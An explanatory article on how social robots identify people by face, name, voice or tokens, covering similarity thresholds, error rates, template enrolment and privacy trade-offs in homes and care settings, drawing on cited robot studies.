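# Recognising people by face and name in social robots: thresholds, consent and privacy at home

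## How a robot tells who is in front of it

A social robot is designed to interact with people through speech, gesture and some response to their moods. Social robots greet visitors in entrance halls, keep older people company and coach patients through exercise. Some also store what people tell them so that they can refer to it in later conversations. To do that, the robot must first identify the person it is talking to. Most systems compare the face in front of the camera with stored faces, and some also compare the name a person gives with a list of stored names.

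Identifying people is harder for a robot in a home than for a phone. Okitani and Hagiwara (2026), in *Multimodal Person Concept Model for Person Identification under Varying Observation Conditions*, point out that a domestic robot may have only a few observations of each person to learn from, while clothes, posture and background noise change between meetings. They also designed their system to work without being told how many people to expect, which is realistic because few households could give an exact number.

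### Detection, verification and identification

Face detection finds a face in the picture and marks where it is. It needs no stored data about anyone, and it is enough for a robot that only has to look towards whoever is there.

A robot recognises a face by comparing it with stored data about people it knows. A neural network turns each face image into a face embedding, a list of numbers (often 512) computed so that embeddings of the same person lie close together. Enrolment means storing one or more of a person's embeddings, called their template, with their name. When a new face appears, the software computes its embedding and scores how close it is to a template, commonly by cosine similarity, which runs from -1 to 1. The system treats the two faces as the same person if the score is at or above a set value, called the threshold.

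The robot can use the score for verification or identification. In verification, a person claims an identity and the system checks that claim against one template (1:1), as when someone unlocks a phone with their face. In identification, nobody has to claim an identity, and the system compares a sample from one person with all its templates. *Biometric recognition*, guidance from the ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, describes this as a one-to-many (1:N) process.

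Identification can be closed-set or open-set, and the difference matters a great deal in a home. *Verification and Identification in ECG biometric on large-scale* (2026) defines the two for heartbeat signals, but its definitions also apply to faces. In a closed set, every person who turns up already has a template, while in an open set some do not, and the system must be able to reject them. A closed-set system cannot report that a face is unknown, so it returns the nearest enrolled person, however poor the match.

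Okitani and Hagiwara's experiment is closed-set in this sense. They recorded six people in their twenties, trained the model on eighteen ten-second clips of each, and tested it on further recordings of the same six with changes to their appearance, the background noise and the transcripts of their speech. Averaged over eight conditions, the model picked the right person 89% of the time. This is a useful measure of how well a robot can tell six known people apart, but it doesn't show how the robot would handle a seventh, because the identification rule always chooses the most probable of the stored people.

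Home robots often encounter bystanders, people the camera sees who neither bought the robot nor enrolled, such as guests, carers and delivery workers. *Multi-modal Open World User Identification* (Irfan, Garcia Ortiz and colleagues, 2021) starts with a newly deployed robot that has no known users, meets people one at a time, and has to add some of them so that it can recognise them later. *A real-time and unsupervised face Re-Identification system for Human-Robot Interaction* (2018) sets up the problem similarly, with a store of faces that grows as unmatched people receive new IDs. It also explains that robots rely on faces because they are usually close enough to see a user's face but too close to see the whole body.

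A home robot usually needs open-set identification. *Rank-1 Identity Consensus Predicts Gallery Enrollment in 1:N Face Matching* (2026) notes that open-set face identification has no standard terminology or protocol, so papers may use different words for someone who is not enrolled.

A product can also make the problem smaller by requiring a second sign of who is at home. Apple's HomeView, a smart display rather than a robot, tells up to six people apart. According to *Here's how HomeView's facial recognition works* (Miller, 2026), it recognises a person only if they have a registered, recently unlocked device on the home's Wi-Fi. It therefore will not recognise a child without a phone, or a resident who left theirs at work.

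### From camera to decision

Irfan and colleagues describe how Pepper and NAO, two robots common in research, identify a person. The robot detects someone and takes a picture. Face recognition software returns a similarity score for every enrolled user, and the system combines these scores with estimates of gender, age and height and with the time of day. It then names the most probable user or labels the person unknown. In the fullest version, the person confirms or corrects that guess on a tablet. A newcomer also enters a name, gender, birth year and height, and the robot takes a new photo for the template.

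Irfan and colleagues' system names a person only if the best candidate scores far enough above the runner-up. Otherwise, it treats the person as unknown. They reason that with two strong candidates there is a real chance of naming the wrong one, which would be embarrassing and could cause security problems. The system also declares everyone unknown in its first four recognitions, whatever the scores, because it has too little data to tell a stranger from a regular user. Those four recognitions may include the same person more than once.

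On a hospital robot that asked for confirmation on a tablet, the recognition sequence took an average of 24.8 seconds for a known patient and 83.6 seconds for a new one. Calculating the patient's identity took about 0.04 seconds of that time.

### From FaceBots to Nadine

Robots have greeted people by name for well over a decade. Mavridis, Emami and colleagues (2009), in *FaceBots*, built a mobile robot that learned faces from its own camera and from tagged Facebook photos. It marked a face as unknown when no stored person stood out. Otherwise, it asked the person to confirm its best guess, and tried its second guess if the answer was no. In a test with five people and 30 training pictures of each, it identified people correctly 98.9% of the time when the pictures came from camera sessions spread over a month, 76.7% when they came from a single session, and about 48% when it had learned from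 Facebook photos alone. The recognition method is long outdated, but a robot still starts with pictures from a single session for every new guest. Botta, Camilleri and colleagues (2020), in *Cloud-based user modeling for social robots*, programmed a Sanbot Elf, a wheeled humanoid, to welcome people to a computer science department in Turin. It photographed whoever approached, sent the picture to a server, greeted the people it matched by name and opened a new record for the rest. Kang, Ben Moussa and Magnenat-Thalmann (2024), in *NADINE*, connected recognition to a large language model's memory of past conversations. When their humanoid in Geneva matches a face to a stored one, it retrieves earlier conversations with that person. Otherwise, it automatically takes a picture and assigns a new user ID.

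### SUMMER, step by step

A correct match matters more in the Geneva group's next system. *Human-Inspired Context-Selective Multimodal Memory for Social Robots* (Kang, Voloshynovskiy and Magnenat Thalmann, 2026) presents SUMMER, a memory framework that stores pictures as well as words. When a scene shows strong emotion or looks unlike earlier scenes, the robot saves the camera image with a short caption. It files these images and past conversations under the individual user. When that user later asks a question, the software retrieves the most relevant conversation and image and passes both to a model that writes the reply.

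The robot has to settle who the user is before any of this starts. The identification step runs as follows:

1. The system compares the name the person gives with stored names, using the Levenshtein ratio, a score from 0 to 1 for how alike two spellings are. A ratio above 0.8 confirms the identity. Between 0.6 and 0.8, the robot asks a brief question to clear up the doubt.
2. It compares the person's face with stored faces, using embeddings from buffalo_s, a model in the open-source InsightFace collection. The threshold is 0.5, which may or may not suit a given household.
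3. If nothing matches, it creates a new user ID, such as 251008_0001, and starts a memory for it.

The face comparison can conclude that the person is somebody new, so it is open-set identification, and builders should test it as such. Kang and colleagues call it "verification", which partly fits because a spoken name is a kind of claim.

The paper does not measure how often the robot mistakes one person for another or fails to recognise someone it has met. Its four studies concern memory and retrieval. In one, 25 people rated 81 computer-generated images for memorability, and SUMMER's scores correlated with their ratings at 0.506. Another measured how well the system finds the right picture for a text query on three public image collections. A third found that responses took a little under 0.9 seconds on average, and the last compared sample answers with those of a model that lacked the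 visual memory. Not testing identification is defensible in a paper about memory, which lists it among its "supporting modules". But the values 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5 come with no error rates, so a builder who copies them cannot tell from the paper how well they work.

### What the two errors do

A false accept happens when the robot's final decision identifies a person as someone else. In a system like SUMMER, the robot then retrieves the wrong person's memories and uses them in its reply, so a guest may hear what a resident said last week. When the conversation ends, the software also stores what the guest said under the resident's ID.

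A false reject happens when the final decision fails to recognise an enrolled person. The robot greets a regular user as a stranger and creates a second profile. That person's history is then split between two profiles, and a later match may return either one. This also slightly reduces privacy, because SUMMER always keeps the first scene for each user as a reference, so a duplicate user means another stored image.

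Both terms describe the robot's final decision, after any question it asks. Engineers usually measure something narrower, the single comparison of two faces:

- The false match rate (FMR) is the share of single comparisons between different people that score at or above the threshold.
- The false non-match rate (FNMR) is the share of single comparisons of the same person that score below it.
- The equal error rate (EER) is the error rate at the threshold where FMR and FNMR are equal.

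Raising the threshold lowers the false match rate (FMR) and raises the false non-match rate (FNMR). The equal error rate (EER), the value at which the two rates are equal, is useful for ranking face models, but it doesn't reflect which mistake a household would mind more.

A search involves many comparisons, so a low FMR can still add up. NIST's *Relating 1:1 and 1:N False Positive Rates* (2022), from the US standards agency that tests face recognition software, gives a simple approximation for the case where false matches are rare. If *n* is the number of enrolled people, the share of searches that wrongly match a stranger to somebody is

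FMR × *n*

If the false match rate (FMR) is 0.1% per comparison, about 0.6% of searches for a stranger return a false match when six people are enrolled, and about 5% when fifty are. NIST points to one algorithm whose false matches don't increase with enrolment in this way. These rates are mostly reassuring for a home, but a robot in a care home or a reception area needs a much lower FMR to do equally well.

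Field figures on how often whole robots misidentify people are rare, but Irfan and colleagues report two measures. The detection and identification rate is the share of encounters with enrolled people in which the system names the right person. The false alarm rate is the share of encounters with new people in which the system mistakes them for someone enrolled. Neither measure matches the errors above exactly. For example, calling one resident by another's name is a false accept, but it appears only as a lower identification rate. The table compares face recognition alone with the combined system, which adds age, height and the other cues.

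| Setting | Enrolled people named correctly: face alone / combined | New people taken for someone enrolled: face alone / combined |
|---|---|---|
| University office, 14 people, 4 weeks | 88% / 93% | 20% / 53% |
| Campus coffee bar, 18 people, 5 days | 50% / 75% | 29% / 79% |
| Cardiac rehabilitation, 13 patients, 5 months | 34% / 38% | 13% / 56% |

The samples are small (the coffee bar's identification rates rest on 12 encounters) and the face software is years old, so these results are not reliable forecasts for a current robot. The failures are more instructive. The coffee-bar robot treated its guess as right unless the customer objected. Some customers did not notice the wrong name, and the speech recognition misheard others, so new customers passed as known ones and some never got a profile. The rehabilitation robot had the opposite problem and did not recognise patients it had met,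 because a software fault created user records without saving the face. Staff enrolled some of these patients again, and the 13 patients ended up with 30 enrolments.

In all three settings the combined system recognised more regulars and also mistook more strangers for regulars. Whether that is an improvement depends on the weight each error gets. Irfan and colleagues score their systems with a loss, where lower is better:

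*L* = *α*(1 − identification rate) + (1 − *α*)(false alarm rate), with *α* = 1 − 1/(average number of encounters per user)

At ten encounters each, *α* is 0.9, so a point lost on regulars counts nine times as much as a point lost on strangers. By this measure the combined system does better at the coffee bar, 0.304 against 0.479, even though it mistook 79% of newcomers for someone else. The argument for this weighting is that a long-term robot meets its regulars far more often than it meets strangers. That seems fair enough when the worst outcome is the wrong coffee, but it is much harder to accept for a robot that may repeat one person's private conversation to another.

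## Deciding whether the robot needs to recognise faces

A robot that remembers people can identify them without using their faces, by having them type a name, show a card, enter a PIN or speak. Whether face recognition is worth having depends on how much people gain from being remembered and how badly the other methods fail.

### What people gain from being remembered

In *Not Forgotten*, Aschenbrenner, Heisler and colleagues (2026) tested a memory for Kim, a humanoid robot head. They asked volunteers for their name and five preferences, such as a comfort food and a dream destination, and entered the answers into the robot's database by hand. A week later, 43 of the volunteers each watched two videos of Kim responding to the same six prompts. In one, Kim gave stock replies, such as suggesting a pizza. In the other, it used the viewer's own answers, such as suggesting ramen to someone who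 had named it as their comfort food.

The viewers rated Kim on scales from 1 to 7. Sociability, the average of "warm", "likeable", "trustworthy" and "friendly", rose from 3.77 without memory to 4.40 with it, a moderate difference of 0.60 standard deviations (Cohen's *d*). Of these, trustworthiness rose the most, from 3.21 to 4.09. The combined score for "creepy", "scary", "uncanny" and "weird" was almost the same for both versions (4.22 and 4.23) and slightly above the middle of the scale, so viewers found Kim a little disturbing either way. Overall, 27 people preferred the version with memory and 16 the one without, a gap that could be due to chance (*p* = 0.093).

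Most of these viewers were students, and Kim brought up only harmless favourites. Aschenbrenner and colleagues acknowledge that people might react differently if a robot unexpectedly recalled something sensitive in a live conversation.

*M2HRI* (Hasan, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports larger effects from a weaker test. Only 15 of the study's 105 observers saw the memory comparison, and they watched two small NAO robots remember somebody else's favourite colour, food and activities. Long-term memory raised ratings of the robots' awareness of preferences (*d* = 3.27), their recall (*d* = 1.68) and the naturalness of the conversation (*d* = 0.80). The first two results mostly confirm that the memory worked, since a robot that has stored someone's favourite colour will seem to know it. The gain in naturalness is more informative, but the sample is small.

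Neither experiment tested whether a robot could tell people apart. The results therefore apply to a robot that always identifies people correctly, and can't show how people feel when it mistakes them for someone else. They also don't support face recognition in particular, because any method that links people to the right memories should bring the same benefit.

People do not want everything brought up again. Participants in *Before Bringing It Up* (2026), a study of AI companions, described both welcome continuity and unwanted reminders of the past. *MeBo Leaves a Piece of You Behind* (2026), which presents a voice companion for older adults, concludes from earlier studies that memory should be accurate, relevant, selective and under the user's control.

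### A coffee robot that relied on email addresses

The best evidence on doing without face recognition comes from a robot arm that made coffee and chatted with customers in a university building. In *RoboCafé in the Open*, Pineda, Kushwaha and colleagues (2026) used the robot's cameras to detect people and classify their expressions, but did not store face features because they were concerned about consent and data storage in a public place. The robot instead recognised regulars by the email address they typed on the kiosk's consent screen. If the address was already on file, the robot greeted the customer as a returning one and could draw on a summary of earlier conversations.

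Over 12 days, RoboCafé took 148 orders from 108 customers. The researchers later used video to identify who had placed each order and check the system's record. Fifteen customers came back, making 40 return visits in total. The system recognised 16 of those visits and missed 24. It also once matched someone to another person's email address.

Customers entered junk or initials instead of a name in about 28% of orders, and six of the 15 repeat customers gave a new name on every visit. Customers typed a well-formed email address in only 11 of the 16 recognised visits. The system presumably recognised the other five because the customer typed the same malformed address again.

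One regular came on 12 days and typed different gibberish for the name and email address every time. The robot greeted this person as a new customer each time and stored the conversation summaries under unrelated keys, so at least 11 of the 24 misses must come from this one customer. Without those 11 visits, the system recognised 16 out of 29, or about 55%, which is better but still poor.

A home could quite easily do better than RoboCafé, where customers got their coffee whatever they typed. A resident who wants the robot to remember a conversation has a reason to enter the right name. A household is also small enough for the robot to show a list of names and let people tap their own. This removes spelling mistakes, although a visitor could still tap a resident's name.

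RoboCafé made 24 false rejects and one false accept, so most of its errors were the safer kind for a robot that stores conversations. The combined system in Irfan and colleagues' coffee bar, by contrast, wrongly identified most newcomers as people already enrolled.

Typing an email address also identifies only the person who placed the order. Customers had company in 46% of orders, and the software could not tell who was speaking, so a friend's remarks could end up in the customer's history. The same could happen at home if one person taps their name and another joins the conversation. Repeated face recognition could help the robot detect the newcomer, but it would still have to work out who was speaking.

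### Cards, phones and PINs

*Faulty Coffees* (Wilson, Robb and colleagues, 2026) used loyalty cards instead of face recognition. Its Robo-Barista, a talking robot head next to a coffee machine, was used for five weeks in the bistro of a housing complex for over-50s in Stockton, England. Each card carried a random four-digit number and a matching code, which a separate scanner read much more reliably than the robot's camera had in an earlier version.

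The robot served 44 coffees to 32 participants, and bistro staff reported many lost and shared cards. Wilson and colleagues don't say how many, so we can't calculate an error rate from these reports. The robot fails to recognise someone who has lost their card (a false reject) and mistakes someone using a borrowed card for its owner (a false accept). In the bistro, a false accept might only lead the robot to offer the borrower the owner's usual coffee, but it would be more serious if the card unlocked personal memories.

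People are less likely to share a phone, but not everyone has one nearby, which is also a weakness of Apple's HomeView. A PIN suits approving something better than starting a conversation, because entering it is deliberate. People forget PINs and share them, and anyone in the room can hear one spoken aloud.

All these methods require the user to do something, which is a drawback in a care setting. Staff in Stockton said the text on the robot's tablet was too small, many residents didn't know how to use a touchscreen, and helping those with poor sight took a lot of time. Face recognition is most justified for someone who would benefit from being remembered but can't manage a card or a screen.

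### Clothes and hair

A camera can also tell people apart without computing a face embedding. In *Pepper Plays: Guess Who?*, Lazkano, Echevarria and colleagues (2026) had the humanoid robot Pepper describe people in words and then play the guessing game with them. Their software asks a visual question-answering model 14 questions about each person, seven about gender, skin colour, hair, beard and glasses, and seven about the person's shirt and jacket. For each question, it takes the most common answer across the frames of a video clip. To compare two clips, it counts the matching answers, giving half a point for colours that partly match.

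Lazkano and colleagues first tested the method on AveRobot, a dataset of 2,664 clips showing 111 people from roughly a robot's point of view, and got an equal error rate (EER) of 15.01%. *Improving user verification in human-robot interaction from audio or image inputs* (Freire-Obregón, Rosales-Santana and colleagues, 2021) had reported EERs of 13.38% with faces alone and 12.22% with faces and voices together on the same dataset. The method's EER is less than three percentage points higher than either, which seems a small loss of accuracy for not storing faces.

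The comparison makes clothes look more useful than they would be in a home. In *AveRobot*, Marras, Marín-Reyes and colleagues (2019) recorded each person in a single session of 6 to 10 minutes, so people had no time to change. When Lazkano and colleagues dropped the seven questions about clothes, the EER rose to 21.06%, and with only gender and hair it reached 32.28%. The method can therefore follow someone for an afternoon, but it can't recognise them the next day in a different shirt. Even taking off a jacket changes some of the answers. The face results are a dated baseline, since they come from 2021 software, which had to work with the awkward angles and uneven lighting of robot cameras.

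An EER of 12% or 15% is also too high for searching a household's templates. If each comparison has the same independent chance of a false match, the chance that a stranger matches at least one of *n* enrolled people is

1 − (1 − FMR)^*n*

With six people enrolled, this gives about a 62% chance of at least one false match at a false match rate (FMR) of 15%, and about 54% at 12.2%. NIST's simpler formula, FMR × *n*, isn't accurate at rates this high. A stricter threshold would lower these figures but cause more missed matches.

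The live game went well, but it was an easier test. Pepper looked at a group of up to seven people, then asked questions to work out which of them a player had in mind. With 29 participants, it guessed correctly 83% of the time. Pepper relied heavily on the player's answers, so this is not a rate of recognising people unaided. In about 17% of cases, the tracking software lost someone and recorded them again as a second person. The model also misjudged the gender of some short-haired women, which the players took with good humour.

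For a home robot, descriptions like these are most useful during a visit. The robot could remember that the guest in the green jumper asked for tea, then delete the description that evening. It could probably leave out the questions about skin colour and gender, which are the most sensitive of the 14 and the most likely to offend if answered wrongly.

### Voice alone

Some robots have no camera. Segura-Bencomo, Maroto-Gómez and colleagues (2026), in *A User Recognition Methodology Based on Voice Biometrics and Dynamic Clustering*, built voice recognition into a furry, rabbit-like robot meant to keep older adults company. The software turns each utterance into an embedding of 128 numbers and groups similar embeddings. If an utterance falls into a known person's group, the robot treats that person as the speaker. If three utterances in a row form a new group, it creates a new profile.

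Ten people tested the robot by reading aloud to it for three to four minutes each. Five already had voice samples in its database of 40 people, and five were new.

- For the returning users, the system handled 85 of 116 utterances correctly (73%). It discarded 14 as noise, assigned one to the wrong person and put the other 16 into a second profile for someone it already knew.
- For the new users, it handled 76 of 107 correctly (71%) and discarded 24 as noise. The remaining seven went into a second profile for one of the newcomers.

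Segura-Bencomo and colleagues reported one wrong identity in 223 utterances, but their scoring was generous. The system sometimes put two people into the same group when it loaded the database, and the researchers counted a later match to that group as correct. They also restarted the system for each participant, so the test could not reveal errors that arise when one speaker follows another. In normal use, the robot keeps the last recognised person as its current user until it recognises someone else. It would therefore treat a guest who starts talking after a resident as the resident until it had heard enough to create a new profile.

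The system may take a while to hear enough speech, because it ignores utterances of fewer than ten words and people often speak to robots in shorter sentences. In the test, only one person spoke at a time, reading aloud, and nobody was over 39, although the robot is meant for older adults. The results are promising for a robot that adjusts its play to whoever is holding it, but too limited to justify using the system in one that repeats private conversations.

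Recognising people by voice instead of by face still involves biometrics. A voiceprint, like a face template, is a set of numbers computed from a person's physical traits to identify them. The rabbit sensibly stores voiceprints rather than recordings, but the household still has biometric data to protect.

### What each function needs

A robot rarely needs the same certainty for everything it does. To say hello, it only has to detect that somebody is there. Leaving out the person's name does little harm and avoids the embarrassment of using the wrong one.

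Personal memories vary more in how sensitive they are. Offering a guest a resident's favourite tea does no harm, but mentioning the resident's test results can't be undone. The robot can rely on a tapped name before offering the tea, but it should have stronger evidence of who is there, and consider who else is listening, before it mentions test results.

A robot that gives reminders can address the wrong person. In *Designing Robots for Families*, Xu, Michaelis and colleagues (2026) placed a mobile robot in eight family homes for about four days each. It gave 77 reminders, 49 of them after its camera had detected a suitable moment. In one home, it mistook the daughter for her mother and gave her the mother's reminder. The families were not very bothered by such mistakes, and most reminders were about things like homework and bedtime. But one boy's morning list also included taking his medicine,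 where a mix-up could do harm.

A family health robot may have to keep several people's schedules apart. *Who Should I Believe?* (2025) uses a scenario in which such a robot tells someone at 4 pm to take their medication, but the person remembers the time as 5 pm. If the robot has also mistaken one family member for another, 4 pm may be the right time for somebody else's tablets. A safer design announces at the set time that a named person has a reminder, and gives the details only after that person has identified themselves. This doesn't need face recognition, though a face match could help a mobile robot find the right person. Neither this design nor face recognition can confirm that anyone has swallowed a tablet.

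Purchases need the account holder's approval. A face match shows at best that the account holder is in the room, and a child may be the one ordering. A PIN or a confirmation on the account holder's phone is better evidence that they agreed to pay.

The recommendations below are judgements based on these failures, and nobody has tested them as a set.

| Function | What it needs | What suffices | Where face recognition helps |
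|---|---|---|---|
| Greeting | Someone is there; a name is optional | Face detection and a general greeting, or a name the person gives for that visit | Greeting regulars by name without asking |
| Personal memories | The right person, and no unwanted listeners | A tapped name or card for harmless preferences; a PIN or phone for anything private | People who agree to it and can't easily use a card or screen, with a question when the robot is unsure |
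| Medication reminders | The right person, medicine and time | A timed announcement by name, with details only after a PIN, card or phone check | Finding the person, but not as the only check before giving details |
| Purchases | The account holder's approval of that purchase | A PIN or confirmation on the account holder's phone | Very little |

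## Turning a face into numbers and comparing them

Face recognition software prepares a face and computes its embedding in the same way whether it is enrolling someone or checking who has just walked in.

### From picture to score

InsightFace's *Choosing a Face Recognition Model*, a guide from the makers of SUMMER's face model, describes a typical sequence:

1. A detector finds the face and marks five landmarks: the eyes, the nose and the two corners of the mouth.
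2. The software aligns the face by turning, scaling and shifting the picture until the landmarks sit in standard positions.
3. It crops the result to 112 by 112 pixels.
4. A neural network turns the crop into an embedding.
5. The software divides the embedding by its length, so that its new length is exactly 1.
6. It multiplies each number by the corresponding number in a stored template and adds up the products.

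The sum in the last step is the dot product. For embeddings of length 1, it equals their cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them. Two embeddings that point the same way score 1, and two at right angles score 0.

The guide's sample code keeps only the largest face in the picture, which works well when one person is holding a phone. In a robot's view of a living room, the largest face usually belongs to the closest person, who may not be the one talking.

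Errors in the early steps are also easy to miss. If a builder skips the alignment or swaps the red and blue channels, the program still runs and the network still returns 512 numbers, but the scores get worse. InsightFace describes such mismatched preparation as by far the most common reason people can't reproduce published accuracy figures.

### How the network learns

Deng, Guo and colleagues (2018), in *ArcFace*, introduced a training method that is still popular in robots. They trained their main model on 5.8 million photos of 85,000 people. During training, every one of those people has a reference vector of length 1. For each photo, the software measures the angle *θ* between the photo's embedding and the right person's reference vector. It then adds a margin of 0.5 radians, or about 29°, to that angle alone and calculates

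loss = −log(*A* / (*A* + *B*))

Here *A* is exp(64 cos(*θ* + 0.5)), and *B* is the sum of exp(64 cos *θ*ⱼ) over the angles *θ*ⱼ to everyone else's reference vectors. Training adjusts the network and the reference vectors to minimise the loss.

Suppose a photo's vector is 40° from the right person's vector and 65° from the nearest wrong one. Without the margin, the right person's cosine is 0.77 and the wrong person's is 0.42, so the loss is almost zero and the network learns almost nothing more from that photo. The margin lowers the right person's cosine to 0.36, below the wrong person's, and the loss rises to about 3.8. Training therefore keeps moving the photo's vector towards the right person's and away from the others until there is a clear gap.

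After training, the software discards the reference vectors and keeps the network, which can also embed the faces of people who were not in the training photos. A robot can therefore enrol a new household without retraining.

Deng and colleagues also trained a smaller network with and without the margin, and tested both on Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), a benchmark of 13,233 news photos of 5,749 people. The margin cut the average angle between a photo and the centre of that person's photos from 34° to 28°. The average angle between a person's centre and the nearest other centre hardly changed, at about 66°. Accuracy rose only from 98.56% to 99.53% on LFW, but it rose from 88.72% to 95.15% on AgeDB-30, which pairs photos taken about 30 years apart.

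### A worked example, and what "0.5" means

As a simplified example, suppose the network gives a resident's enrolment photo the three-number embedding (3, 4, 0). Its length is √(9 + 16 + 0) = 5, so dividing each number by 5 gives the stored template (0.6, 0.8, 0).

A new face produces (4, 4, 2), which has length 6 and becomes (0.667, 0.667, 0.333). The dot product is

0.6 × 0.667 + 0.8 × 0.667 + 0 × 0.333 = 0.933

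Another face produces (2, −1, 2), which has length 3 and becomes (0.667, −0.333, 0.667). Its score is 0.400 − 0.267 + 0 = 0.133, so it is probably not the resident's face, while the first one probably is.

Some software reports the straight-line (Euclidean) distance *d* between two embeddings instead. For embeddings *a* and *b* of length 1, with cosine similarity *s*, the two measures are related as follows:

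*d*² = |*a*|² + |*b*|² − 2(*a* · *b*) = 1 + 1 − 2*s* = 2 − 2*s*

For the first face above, the squared differences add up to 0.133, and 2 − 2 × 0.933 gives the same answer. Turned round, the formula is *s* = 1 − *d*²/2. A "threshold of 0.5" can therefore mean quite different things:

| What the software measures | It reports a match when | Cosine similarity needed | Largest angle allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
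| Cosine similarity, *s* | *s* is at least 0.5 | 0.5 | 60° |
| Cosine distance, 1 − *s* | the distance is at most 0.5 | 0.5 | 60° |
| Squared Euclidean distance, *d*² | the distance is at most 0.5 | 0.75 | 41° |
| Euclidean distance, *d* | the distance is at most 0.5 | 0.875 | 29° |

The 29° limit in the last row is very strict. In Deng and colleagues' test, photos lay 28° on average from the centre of the same person's photos, so this limit would reject many enrolled people even with a very good template. Treating a distance as a similarity in the code is a worse mistake, because the robot then accepts strangers and rejects residents.

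The system in *A real-time and unsupervised face Re-Identification system for Human-Robot Interaction* accepts a Euclidean distance of up to 1.215 between embeddings of length 1. This corresponds to a cosine similarity of only 0.26, so the threshold is far looser than the 0.5 from Kang and colleagues. The system uses an older network, so its threshold doesn't show what a current model needs. Anyone who copies the 0.5 should first check which measure their own code returns.

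### Enrolling people well

A template built from several pictures is better than one built from a single picture, up to a point. Suppose each picture of a person lies 28° from the centre of all their pictures, and the pictures stray from it in unrelated directions. If the template is the average of *k* pictures, a new picture scores about

*c*² / √(*c*² + (1 − *c*²)/*k*), where *c* = cos 28° = 0.88

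One stored picture gives a score of 0.78 and five give 0.86, but the score cannot exceed 0.88 however many are stored, so most of the benefit comes from the first few pictures.

This works only if the pictures differ. Five taken in five seconds share the same light, expression and camera angle, so they tend to err in the same direction. This fits the FaceBots result, in which Mavridis and colleagues got much better recognition from pictures spread over a month than from a single session.

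In *A real-time and unsupervised face Re-Identification system*, accuracy rose as the system kept more embeddings per person, then levelled off at about 15. That system stored faces as they arrived from video, so many were probably near-duplicates, and fewer well-chosen pictures may work as well. For a home, five to ten pictures seems reasonable, ideally taken on two different days. They should show the person facing the camera and turned slightly to each side, in daylight and lamplight, and with and without glasses. The robot's own camera should take them, because a small robot on the floor sees an adult's face from well below.

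The software can average the embeddings of these pictures into one template or keep them separately. Deng and colleagues average all the embeddings of a person, which saves space and reduces the effect of odd frames. The software must then scale the average back to length 1. Without this step, the average of two embeddings that score 0.5 against each other would have a length of 0.87, which would lower every later score by 13%.

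Averaging works less well for someone who looks very different in two sets of pictures, because the average may not be close to either set. Storing several embeddings per person avoids this, but gives a stranger more chances to match. With six people and five embeddings each, the robot makes 30 comparisons instead of six. At a false match rate (FMR) of 0.1%, the NIST approximation predicts that up to 3% of strangers will match somebody, compared with 0.6% for six comparisons. The true rate with 30 comparisons is probably lower, because embeddings of the same person resemble each other.

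*COOL* (Huber, Hammele and Pirk, 2026) describes a useful compromise for an office robot that learns who owns which object. The robot scores a candidate with a weighted mix of the average similarity and the best one. It accepts the candidate only if the score is high enough, enough stored observations are close, and the runner-up is clearly behind. The paper describes this rule for whole-body and object embeddings, but it could work for faces too.

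A bad picture harms recognition for as long as it stays in a template, so the software should check pictures before adding them. Freire-Obregón and colleagues ranked the faces in each clip by the detector's confidence, an automatic image-quality score and the amount of visible edge detail. They then picked up to four good faces whose rankings differed, to avoid near-identical frames. During enrolment, the software should also compare the new pictures with each other, since one that doesn't match the rest may show somebody who walked past. Comparing them with existing templates can show that the person is already enrolled or closely resembles someone who is.

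Even a good picture is useless if the robot saves it under the wrong name. In *Cognitive architecture aided by working-memory for self-supervised multi-modal humans recognition* (2021), a robot collected and labelled its own pictures while talking to people, with no human help. It got some participants' names wrong, and the paper suggests asking again when the software's confidence is low. In a home, showing the name on a screen before saving it would catch most of these mistakes.

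### Updating a template without absorbing someone else

Faces change, so some systems update their templates automatically. In *A real-time and unsupervised face Re-Identification system*, the system adds the embedding of every face that matches a known person to that person's stored embeddings. This helps it adapt to changes such as new haircuts, but a single wrong match can change whose face matches the template.

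With a threshold of 0.5, or 60°, a robot correctly rejects a resident's sister whose face normally lies 65° from the resident's template and scores 0.42. But if one blurred frame puts her at 55°, she scores 0.57, and the robot stores that frame as the resident's. If it compares new faces with each stored embedding separately, the sister's ordinary face may now be only 10° from the blurred frame and score 0.98. From then on, the robot mistakes her for the resident and stores more pictures of her at every visit.

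Averaging slows this down but doesn't prevent it. If the template is the average of nine good pictures, the first blurred frame raises the sister's score to 0.498, just below the threshold. A second one raises it to 0.56. (The example puts all the angles in one plane. With 512 numbers the drift would be less tidy, but the mechanism is the same.)

The system in *A real-time and unsupervised face Re-Identification system* reduces the risk of a false match by requiring at least three close embeddings before it accepts one. When it accepted the single nearest embedding instead, it matched 16.0% of faces to the wrong person and failed to recognise 0.8%. With the stricter rule, those figures were 2.8% and 4.6%, which is a good trade-off for a robot that stores conversations. Three embeddings from the same second of video can still share an error, though, so the rule works best when they come from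 different occasions.

It is safer to update a template only after something other than the face, such as a PIN, has confirmed who the person is. The robot should also keep the original enrolment embeddings unchanged and reject any new picture that scores poorly against them. Automatic merging also needs care. Huber and colleagues' robot periodically joins similar clusters, which repairs duplicate profiles but could also combine the profiles of two siblings.

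Occasionally adding pictures isn't enough for children, because the original ones go out of date. Ageing makes matching harder. Buffalo_s, the small model in SUMMER, had an F1 score (which counts both missed and false matches) of 99.68% on LFW and 94.45% on a version with larger age gaps, in tests published on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Those photos mostly show adults, so a parent can't use the results to predict how long a four-year-old's template will last.

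Replacing a young child's template every six months and a teenager's every year would be a cautious starting point, though these intervals are guesses. The robot can also track match scores from visits when the child's identity is certain, and ask a parent to arrange new pictures when those scores start to fall. It should delete the old template once it has a new one, partly because a younger sibling may grow to match it.

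Changing the face model also means enrolling everyone again, because embeddings from different networks cannot be compared. A robot that has kept only embeddings will need new pictures of everyone.

### Why robots do worse than the benchmarks

According to InsightFace, buffalo_s scores 99.70% on LFW, which means it gets about 18 of the test's 6,000 photo pairs wrong. Freire-Obregón and colleagues' best equal error rate (EER) from faces alone was 13.38% on the robot-view dataset AveRobot. Each round of their test had 800 pairs showing the same person and 800 showing different people, so that rate is about 107 mistakes in each group.

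Harder pictures explain part of the difference. In the Hugging Face tests, the same model scored 99.68% on LFW but 92.61% on a version with larger differences in head position, where the detector also found no usable face in about 2% of cases. AveRobot adds dim corridors and eight different cameras, some of which produced flickering, interlaced video. Ageing and haircuts can't explain the difference, because everyone was filmed in a single session.

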